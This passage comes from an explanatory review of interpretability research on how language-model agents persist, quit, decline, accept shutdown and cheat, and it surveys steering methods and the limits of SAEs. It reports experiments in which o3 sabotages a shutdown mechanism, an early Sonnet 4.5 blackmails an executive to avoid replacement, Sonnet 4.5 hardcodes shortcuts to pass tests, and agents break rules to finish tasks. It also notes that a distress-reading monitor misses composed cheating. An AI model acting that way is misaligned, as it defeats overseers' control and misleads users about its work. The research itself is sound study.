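Yap takes this as a sign that the model has already decided by the end of the prompt, and thinks its recurrent layers store the decision. These layers, three-quarters of the total, pass a running summary from token to token. The experiment cannot confirm their role because it did not test an ordinary transformer, which might show the same result.

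### Do turns measure persistence?

Yap's prompts defined persistence as willingness to retry, to vary the strategy and to avoid handing the problem back, but the behavioural test counted turns, up to five. An agent gets the highest possible score if it repeats one failed search five times or asks the user five questions, but scores 2 if it fixes the problem on its second attempt. Because the count stops at five, the test also can't distinguish an agent that would have given up after six turns from one that would have continued for sixty.

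The failed persistence result is therefore hard to interpret. The vector may not control persistence, or it may change how the agent responds to failure in a way that the number of turns does not measure. Yap's probe for persistence was also the weakest of the five.

A deeper problem with turn counts is that persistence is only useful when further work might succeed, and an average doesn't show whether an agent persists in those cases. Suppose one agent searches three times with a slow search tool and three times with a permanently broken one, while another searches five times with the slow tool and once with the broken one. Both average three searches, but only the second responds to the evidence.

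Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show this difference. When they gave Qwen3-8B permission to answer without evidence, it stopped searching earlier, which would register as lower persistence if measured by turn count. But on 55% of the questions whose search tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before it had seen any real results. The researchers also wrote a running count of useless results into the agents' context, but the agents didn't base their decision to stop on it. Agents with an option to leave the task were no more likely to use it as useless results accumulated. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, leaving depended on the evidence only when the researchers disabled the failing tool after five useless results.

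Researchers should therefore test a persistence feature on matched tasks in which the tool fails equally often at first but recovers in only some. Steering that lengthens every run by two turns would count as a general push to continue. It would be closer to what people usually mean by persistence if it added turns only where the agent has signs of progress.

### Leaving a conversation

Ending a conversation differs from giving up on a task, and researchers study it partly because it may bear on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account. If a model leaves because of something like discomfort, that might be evidence about such interests. Ensign and colleagues found that models left after abuse and harmful requests, but also when a user asked about something disgusting or correctly pointed out a mistake. In one such case, a Qwen model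 wrote that it was leaving because it no longer trusted itself to provide accurate information.

One small study, posted on a forum, looked for the feature behind the choice to stay in a conversation or leave it in Gemma-3-12B. It used BailBench, Ensign and colleagues' set of 1,630 prompts, about 90% of which are harmful requests. The model first complied with a prompt or refused it. A message then paused the conversation for a "well-being check" and asked the model to choose between continuing and moving to a new conversation. The study kept about 16,000 runs in which the order of the two options didn't affect the model's choice.

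To separate leaving from refusing, the study computed a direction for each while holding the other fixed. The leaving direction came from comparing runs where the model left with runs where it continued, using only runs where it had complied. The refusal direction came from comparing runs where the model refused with runs where it complied, using only runs where it continued. Steering with either direction still affected both behaviours. The study then found that SAE feature 4957 at layer 31 changed the rate of leaving strongly and the rate of refusal very little. Subtracting this feature's direction from the refusal direction left a direction that changed the rate of refusal strongly and the rate of leaving very little.

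The study does not fully separate refusing from leaving, because it applied the two edits at different times. It added feature 4957 only while the model was choosing whether to leave, after the model had already refused or complied, so this edit could not change the reply. It applied the refusal edit only during the reply. That edit's small effect on leaving shows that the choice to leave did not depend much on whether the model had just refused. To show that the two directions control different things, researchers would need to apply each one at both points.

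Behavioural evidence also suggests that refusing and leaving differ, though the results depend on how a model can leave. Ensign and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3-8B whose weights had been edited to suppress refusal. With some exit methods, the share of cases in which the model left without refusing rose from 3% to as much as 31%. But when the model was asked in a message whether it wanted to leave, as in the Gemma study, two of the three edited versions left less often than the original.

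#### Explanation or discomfort

The texts that most strongly activated feature 4957 were definitions, policy documents and answers to frequently asked questions, and had little to do with distress. This suggested that the feature tracks explanation, so the study changed the message that offered the choice, without steering the model. Compared with the original message, which made explaining the choice optional, forbidding an explanation roughly halved the rate of leaving, and requiring an explanation more than doubled it.

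An instruction about format changed the choice so much that it is risky to read the choice as a report of discomfort. The result also doesn't establish that feature 4957 is responsible, because requiring an explanation makes the model write several sentences before choosing, and those sentences could affect the choice through other features. Deleting feature 4957 while still requiring an explanation would test whether it is responsible. If it is, the extra cases of leaving should mostly disappear.

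The study suggests that explaining puts the model in a more reflective state, where its safety training makes a harmful conversation harder to justify. In a check on 50 samples, steering greatly changed the rate of leaving, but the share of attention going to the first exchange stayed at 23–24%. The check therefore found no sign of one version of this idea, that the feature directs more attention to the harmful request.

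The study also tested a reasoning model, Kimi K2-Thinking, whose written reasons for leaving were mostly about safety rules and gave no sign of discomfort. The steering and the test of explanations cover only Gemma. The study also used only one of the ways of offering the choice that Ensign and colleagues had tried, and they estimated that 22% of apparent decisions to leave under this method were false positives. The message in the Gemma study also said that the model's answer would not affect the current conversation, so the study measured a stated choice and not an actual departure. Emotion vectors, which are directions associated with particular emotions, could be used to test for discomfort more directly.

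### Answering or declining

The features behind declining a factual question are better understood. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. For each SAE feature $j$, they then compared how often the feature was active on the last token of the entity's name:

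$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ is the fraction of unknown entities on which the feature is active, and $f_j^{\text{known}}$ is the same fraction for known entities. A feature active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known players scores 0.7 for players. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four types. This favours features that respond to unfamiliar entities in general over features specific to sport. They found a feature for known entities by reversing the subtraction.

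Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question. Ten random SAE features, increased by the same amount, served as a comparison. Editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. Increasing the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the model normally declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born. With the known-entity feature increased, it described him as a professional baseball player and gave a date of birth.

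The steering edits were about twice as long as the normal activation, so the removal test better shows what the feature does in ordinary use. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the mechanism. When the model answers a question about a familiar person, attention heads in later layers attend to the name and copy facts about the person to the end of the prompt. Turning up the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, even for familiar names, while turning up the known-entity feature increased it. These features therefore affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer.

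#### The default response

Researchers found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that makes it decline questions by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant something, and features for known people and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognises the name, the "can't answer" features weaken and it replies "Basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress those features, so the model declines. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport.

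This circuit may also explain how a model can give a confident wrong answer. When asked for a paper by a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one he did not write. Its known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. The model thus answers partly because it recognises the person, even when it does not know the fact. The circuit is incomplete, though. Turning up the unknown-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, and most interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' usual activity.

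Other models have the opposite default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B normally attempted an answer, and all 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. A search of 32,768 SAE features found several that marked refusals but none that marked made-up answers. A detector for upcoming made-up answers may therefore have nothing to detect in this model, because the model invents answers by default when no refusal signal appears.

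The same experiments show that measuring only the first word of a reply can exaggerate a feature's control over stopping. Qwen3-1.7B's refusals usually begin with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Steering with one SAE feature, number 2191, changed the most likely first word to one typical of refusals on all 30 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly. But only about a third of such openings led to refusals. In the rest, the model gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same word, without editing its activations, produced about the same share of refusals. The feature seems to control how the reply opens, after which the model continues the text as it ordinarily would.

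Steering away from refusal mostly replaced refusals with wrong answers, while 93–100% of originally correct answers stayed correct. So this model had little usable knowledge about the questions it had refused.

### Accepting shutdown

In a shutdown, someone else ends the model's work, and the model's choice is whether to allow it. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried to make a very small model accept shutdown more often. The model read short scenarios and chose between two options, labeled A and B, one that kept a process running and one that let it stop. The experiment compared the probabilities of the two letters. There was no real process for the model to protect, so the result concerns stated choices rather than actions.

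The steering direction came from the gradient of the difference between the two options' scores. On new scenarios, it changed only 2 of 84 eligible choices from continuing to stopping. In both cases, the model had already chosen to stop when the options appeared in the reverse order, so the edit may have countered a preference for one answer letter more than it changed the model's attitude to shutdown. The procedure tried up to five strengths per prompt and kept an edit only if it produced the desired answer. Davaripour notes that a fair comparison would give another method the same number of attempts.

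In a behavioural test with tools, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Even when o3 was instructed in advance to allow the shutdown, it sometimes sabotaged the mechanism, though less often.

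Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a rival explanation: the models had conflicting instructions and did not know which took priority. The investigators built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. They then changed the instructions:

| What the model was told | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
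| Solve the problems; a shutdown warning appears partway through | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting all the answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The strict definition also counts harmless actions, such as submitting answers early, so the 7% figure does not mean that 93% of runs involved sabotage. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

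Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. With advance notice, every run that failed to comply included a statement that the model needed to finish its task or save its progress, and 89% of these runs also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. In its version of the test, Google DeepMind found Palisade's instructions less effective than its own, so the exact wording evidently matters a great deal.

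Critics commenting on Google DeepMind's post accepted the results but disputed the interpretation. They argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is already showing the behaviour that worries safety researchers. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal, so a model could reach the same conclusion in many other settings. An explicit instruction may override that reasoning without removing it, and developers cannot write one for every situation.

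One of the investigators replied that avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task is different from having a general tendency to stay switched on. A general tendency should still produce some resistance when shutdown comes after the task, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini showed none in those runs. A weak tendency that instructions easily override would also fit those results, but the simpler explanation is that the models resisted shutdown because the task was unfinished.

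## What happens inside a model that keeps failing at a task?

A model that cannot complete its task can say so, try again or cheat. Researchers study this choice with coding tasks that have no honest solution, such as writing a function that must run impossibly fast. The model can still pass the tests by exploiting a flaw in them, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code. Scoring well without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, activity along a direction associated with desperation rises over repeated failures, and adding that direction to the model's activations makes cheating more likely.

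### Building the emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories back through the model, averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, and then averaged over all the stories for one emotion. The vector for emotion $e$ is

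$$v_e = (I - P)\left(\bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}\right)$$

where $\bar h_e$ is the average activation for that emotion. Subtracting the average over all 171 emotions removes what the stories have in common. Multiplying by $I - P$ deletes the part of the vector that lies along the main directions in which emotionally neutral texts vary, so that the vector is less likely to reflect topic or style.

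The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. Changing only the stated dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, increased the "terrified" reading in later layers. The vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between two activities at a time and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score. An activity with a 200-point lead is chosen about three times in four. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

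### "Desperate" and cheating

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, tracks the "desperate" reading during one task. Sonnet 4.5 had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within a time limit that no honest solution could meet. The reading was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and used it to write a shortcut that would not work on lists in general. The reading fell once the shortcut passed the tests.

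That episode shows only a correlation, so the researchers steered the model on a set of similar tasks. Steering toward "desperate" increased cheating, and steering toward "calm" reduced it. Press accounts of the study reported cheating rates from about 5% to 70%.

Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating, and the model wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A monitor that only looks for distress in the text would miss those cases.

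In another experiment, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Again, adding "desperate" raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "nervous" also raised it, as did adding a moderate amount of "anger". A large amount of "anger" made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to bargain with. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

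### What "desperate" might stand for

None of this is evidence that the model feels desperate, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. They built the vectors from stories about fictional characters, and the vectors also respond to other people's emotions. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active while the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. A model that predicts human writing has to represent desperation to predict what desperate people do, whether or not it feels anything. The vectors also track whichever emotion matters to the current passage, and the researchers found no evidence that they encode a lasting emotional state of the assistant.

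*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the weaker claim that the model has "functional emotions", meaning representations that affect its behaviour much as emotions affect human behaviour. Human emotions do not have uniform neural signatures, and they reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. The vectors change Claude's output, but the paper finds no such reorganisation.

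"Desperate" could also be a misleading name for the direction. The words it promotes most include "urgent" and "bankrupt", and it became active when Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was using up its token budget. Stories about desperate people tend to involve deadlines, repeated failure and someone who finally breaks a rule, and averaging over such stories cannot separate these elements. The direction is least likely to represent a simple count of failures, because its activation falls when a cheat passes the tests, even though the earlier failures are still in the text.

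*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the model may represent situations, such as "an agent with few options left". Emotion vectors would then pick up part of this representation because people describe such situations in emotional terms. Peiris draws on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which tried to prove an unprovable statement. Its "desperate" reading rose during genuine attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial version of the problem. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris takes this as a sign that the vectors track whether the model has a finished answer to present. But a person who wrongly believed the proof would also feel satisfied, so the episode is equally consistent with the vectors representing emotions.

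The results of tests of destructive actions are harder to explain by emotion alone. Vectors for positive emotions made the model more destructive and vectors for negative emotions made it less so, whereas the "desperate" vector had made it cheat more. A "perfectionist" vector, which represents a personality trait, also made the model less destructive, as "paranoia" did. Both vectors could plausibly make the model act as if the situation calls for care.

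Peiris proposes checking whether SAE features for reward hacking become active before the "desperate" reading rises. That would show which comes first, though not which causes the cheating. A more direct test would be to build one vector from stories about urgent but hopeful situations, such as a rescue, and another from stories about minor failures, such as losing a friendly game. Steering the model with each vector during the coding tasks would show whether urgency or failure alone is enough to increase cheating.

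### Replications in other models

The arrangement of the vectors replicates fairly well. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for the same number of emotions in two small open models, using nine stories per emotion. The main axis along which the vectors differed matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Sonnet 4.5. The match with ratings of intensity was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. The study did not steer the models, so it did not test whether the vectors affect cheating.

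In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether steering a model's emotions changes its later choices. They steered seven open models towards positive or negative emotion while the models processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and asked the models which zone to continue in. Even when the text was identical in every condition, positive steering made five of the models favour the steered zone more, while steering in random directions had much smaller effects. The effect was about as large when the text described another person's visit. The models therefore seem to store the emotion as a property of the zone rather than as a record of how they themselves felt there.

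The evidence on cheating in other models is thin. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a write-up of one person's experiments on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, told the model that it had failed seven times and would be shut down if it failed again. Its results depended heavily on how the model could cheat:

| Steering | Falsely marking the solution as verified | Copying a stored answer |
|---|---|---|
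| None | 26% | 46% |
| Towards "calm" | 22% | 13% |
| Towards "calm" and "confident" | 44% | 8% |
| Away from "calm" and "confident" | 4% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 runs, and two AI judges agreed only moderately on which runs counted as cheating. "Calm" alone did not increase cheating on either task, which is consistent with the results for Sonnet 4.5. But when copying was possible, steering in either direction reduced cheating, as a general disturbance to the model might. Labels can also mislead in other settings. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago, 2026) found that "calm" and "desperate" both raised a small cybersecurity model's task score by about two percentage points.

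### Separating cheating from admitting failure

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, looked for a representation of the choice to hack the tests or not, rather than of an emotion. They used transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on impossible coding tasks for up to 120 turns. An AI judge marked the passages where the model hacked the tests and the passages where it explicitly declined to, usually by accepting that the tests would fail. The researchers then took the activations from each kind of passage and subtracted the average activation over the rest of the same transcript.

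The resulting "hack" and "decline" directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means pointing the same way and 0 means perpendicular. If two directions of length 1 have cosine $c$, the share of each one's squared length that lies along their common part is

$$\frac{1+c}{2} = \frac{1+0.35}{2} \approx 0.68$$

So about two-thirds of what distinguishes hacking from ordinary reasoning also distinguishes honest refusal to hack. Meek and colleagues suggest that the common part reflects the end of the reasoning and pressure to complete the task, since both kinds of passage usually come late, just before the model acts. A simple comparison of hacking with other reasoning would mix this up with the decision to cheat. They removed it by subtracting one scaled direction from the other:

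$$u = \frac{\hat v_{\text{hack}} - \hat v_{\text{decline}}}{\lVert \hat v_{\text{hack}} - \hat v_{\text{decline}}\rVert}$$

They then capped the activation along $u$ at a threshold $\tau$ while the model reasoned:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; h\cdot u - \tau)\,u$$

Capping lowers a component only when it exceeds a threshold, so it leaves most of the reasoning unchanged. With a threshold of 8, a component of 11 falls to 8 and a component of 5 stays at 5. Capping cut the hacking rate from 27% to 3% or less, with no significant change in how many solvable problems the model solved. Adding a vector optimised directly to make the model decline hacks reduced the rate to 0%. Prompting the model with a written list of principles against reward hacking reduced it to 2%, though the researchers expect prompts to lose their effect over long tasks.

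The direction $u$ is probably not specific to failing at code, because the words it promotes include "trick" and "disguise", and adding it made characters in the model's short stories lie more often. Measuring $u$ and a "desperate" vector in the same model would show whether desperation leads to cheating through this direction.

### Probes for success at each step

An agent could also give up or cheat because it represents its current attempt as failing. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, looked for such a signal in Llama-2-7B agents trained for two text-based environments. In ScienceWorld, agents carry out school science experiments, and in ALFWorld they do household chores. To score a step, the researchers let the agent continue from that point $N$ times and averaged the final rewards:

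$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_t, e_i)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the run up to step $t$ and $e_i$ is one possible continuation. This is close to the reinforcement-learning notion of value that inspired the value axis. Kaur and colleagues labelled a step as a success or a failure if its score was typical of one group and not the other, then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and step.

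| Test tasks | Probe accuracy, steps 2–10 |
|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 83–100% |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 50–100% |
| ALFWorld | 60–95% |

All the ALFWorld accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests that each probe was tested on only about 20 cases. Accuracy was also highest at step 2, when the agent had barely started, so the probes may partly detect easy tasks instead of tracking progress.

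Steering the ScienceWorld agent towards success raised its accuracy by only 1.1%. The steering added the difference between successful and failing activations once, at step 3. Sampling several attempts and keeping the best raised accuracy by 2.8%, and two forms of further training raised it by 4.2% and 6.8%. The small gain from steering is unsurprising if the direction mainly reflects how well a run is going, since adding it would not give the agent information about what to do next. Kaur and colleagues call the result preliminary, and larger or repeated edits might help more.

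### Agents told not to stop

Developers often instruct agents to keep going until a task is done. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests how this instruction affects agents when finishing requires breaking a rule. The benchmark has 97 office scenarios, such as releasing a batch of payments when one still lacks a required signature. Nobody is available to approve an exception, so the agent can follow the rule only by leaving the task unfinished and reporting back. The rule appears either in the user's request or in an internal document that the agent has to read.

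In the persistence condition, the agent's instructions tell it to finish the task, the request adds "don't stop until it's fully done", and the software sends the agent back to work up to six times if it stops early. Across 12 open models, the average violation rates were:

| Where the rule appears | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

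The averages combine very different results from individual models. With persistence, gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7% of the document rules and GLM 5.3 broke only 1.0%. Ignorance of the rule explains very few violations. In 98.3% of the document cases with persistence, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 89% of a smaller sample, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Like the agents that kept using a search tool they had judged useless, these agents had the relevant information and did not act on it.

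The instruction to continue seems to matter more than the extra turns. Half of the additional violations came before the software first sent the agent back to work. When the software sent the agent back without telling it to continue, violations rose significantly in only one of 24 comparisons. Plain instructions clearly changed behaviour. Yap's persistence vector had no clear effect, though it was tested on a different model with a different measure.

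*Unfinished-Bench* records what agents do and write but not their activations, so it cannot show whether persistence works through anything like the "desperate" direction. Researchers could use its matched runs to test whether activation along that direction rises when a tool blocks the permitted route, and whether adding the "calm" direction at that point makes the agent stop and report.

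## Why can a successful intervention still mislead?

Suppose turning up one SAE feature raises the share of games in which the betting agent quits from 40% to 80%. The edit makes the agent quit more often, but the feature may not be what makes it quit in ordinary games. The SAE may have separated the features badly, or the edit may cause quitting through a mechanism the agent does not normally use. The feature's label may also be wrong, or the 80% may be a chance result, selected because it was the highest of several hundred.

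### What an SAE loses and merges

An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, so part of every activation belongs to no feature. In a 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, but one on the SAE's reconstructions was significantly worse, so the SAE had discarded relevant information. If an agent's decision to quit depends on information that the SAE discards, switching off features one by one will miss the cause. Editing the reconstruction error, $x-\hat x$, would show whether it affects the decision.

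SAEs can also split one concept among several features. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the activation contains a direction $p$ whenever the agent is about to quit, plus a perpendicular direction $c$ when it is quitting because it is nearly broke. Both have length 1. With separate features for $p$ and $c$, a nearly broke agent that is about to quit produces two readings of 1, which add up to 2. With a merged feature along $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, it produces one reading of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the penalty is smaller with the merged feature.

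The "about to quit" feature is then zero in exactly the games where the agent quits for lack of money. Setting it to zero there changes nothing, even if the quitting depends on $p$. A sign of absorption is a feature that is zero even though the activation has a large component along its direction. Projection removal would still work in these games, because it removes $p$ whatever the feature's value.

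Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, measures this by pairing the most similar directions in two SAEs' dictionaries and comparing their average similarity with the average for two random dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that SAEs can function alike without learning the same features, so good performance does not rule out this problem.

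The result of an intervention can depend on the random seed used in training the dictionary. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 dictionaries on an astronomy model. Changing only the seed moved the steering score by up to 18.4 percentage points, and reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would steer well. All 15 did better than random directions, but 13 did worse than a difference of means. A stopping feature found with one SAE is therefore more convincing if SAEs trained from other seeds contain a similar feature with a similar effect.

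### SAEs against simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 models. An AI judge scored each steered reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

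A reply that gets zero on any of the three counts as zero overall, so a fluent text about the concept earns nothing if it ignores the user's question. These are the averages:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
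| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature. Simply counting words scored 0.914 on detection, so a high detection score may reflect little more than vocabulary. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to their published labels, which often describe single words and miss broader concepts.

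The Google DeepMind work found a similar gap in detection. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples of harmful requests. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also found no consistent advantage for SAEs in probing, and *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

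Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after these results, though they still found SAEs useful for spotting misleading patterns in a dataset. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later move towards work it can test on concrete tasks.

#### The case for well-chosen features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* underestimated SAEs. They matched SAE features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the average steering score came close to the *AxBench* score for LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, though prompting still did better. Surprisingly, the features worked almost as well without a step that screened them for their effect on the output, so features that matched a topic well often steered towards it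 too.

The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from the original *AxBench* concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. The tags may be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original concepts. A bigger limitation is that the method starts with the SAE's existing features and looks for names that fit them. Researchers studying quitting in models start with that concept and need the SAE to contain a feature for it, which this method does not guarantee.

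A clear description of a feature is also weak evidence that the feature will steer a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how interpretable their features were with how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. Selecting features by how much they changed the next-token probabilities raised steering scores by 52.52% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero.

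#### Do SAEs beat random dictionaries?

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly recovered the most common features. This is discouraging for research on stopping, because an agent's reason for leaving a slot machine is probably rare in the ordinary text that researchers train SAEs on.

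Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations but forced each dictionary direction to stay close to a random starting direction. These SAEs scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). High scores on these tests therefore do not show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

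The nearly random dictionaries could still learn a considerable amount, because their directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from where they started (a cosine of 0.8). If $r$ is the starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, the allowed direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ has a cosine of 0.6 with $f$, compared with zero for $r$. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for normal SAEs at the same sparsity levels.

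Trained dictionaries help on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE readings to match corresponding items in areas such as formal mathematics. The trained SAE significantly outperformed a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons. The equivalent check for a stopping feature would be to run the whole search and steering procedure on a random dictionary and measure how strong its best "stopping feature" appears.

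### Edits that create their own effect

Large edits can push a network into states that it never reaches on its own, where even meaningless directions seem to work. In the astronomy study, random edits scored 13.4% in the main comparison but reached 48% at large doses. Reporting only the best score across all doses would have credited a real direction with effects that came from this general disturbance.

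Small edits can be just as misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number $x$ it receives:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only the third entry of $h$ carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

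Now we run the network on input 1 and patch in activations from a run on input 3, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(2,1,1)$, and the output changes from 1 to 3, as if the input had been 3. But the third entry is still 1. The first entry supplied the information about the new input, and the second, which is normally dormant, passed it to the output.

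The patched state is abnormal because its second entry is 1, while that entry is 0 in every normal state. Researchers would miss this if they checked only lengths, because the edit is half as long as the difference between the two normal states, and the patched state's length lies between theirs. They therefore need to check whether each part of an edited activation stays within its usual range.

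#### The illusion in GPT-2

The same thing can happen in a language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small normally continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this choice. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have a desired effect when patched.

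| What they patched in the layer-8 MLP | Reduction in the correct name's lead |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |

Patching the whole activation slightly increased the correct name's lead, while patching one direction within it nearly halved the lead. Part of that direction is disconnected, meaning that the MLP's output matrix maps it to zero. The matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 input dimensions have no effect on the output, and many directions could produce such illusions. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect. By contrast, a direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a similar test, falling from 140.7% to 127.5%.

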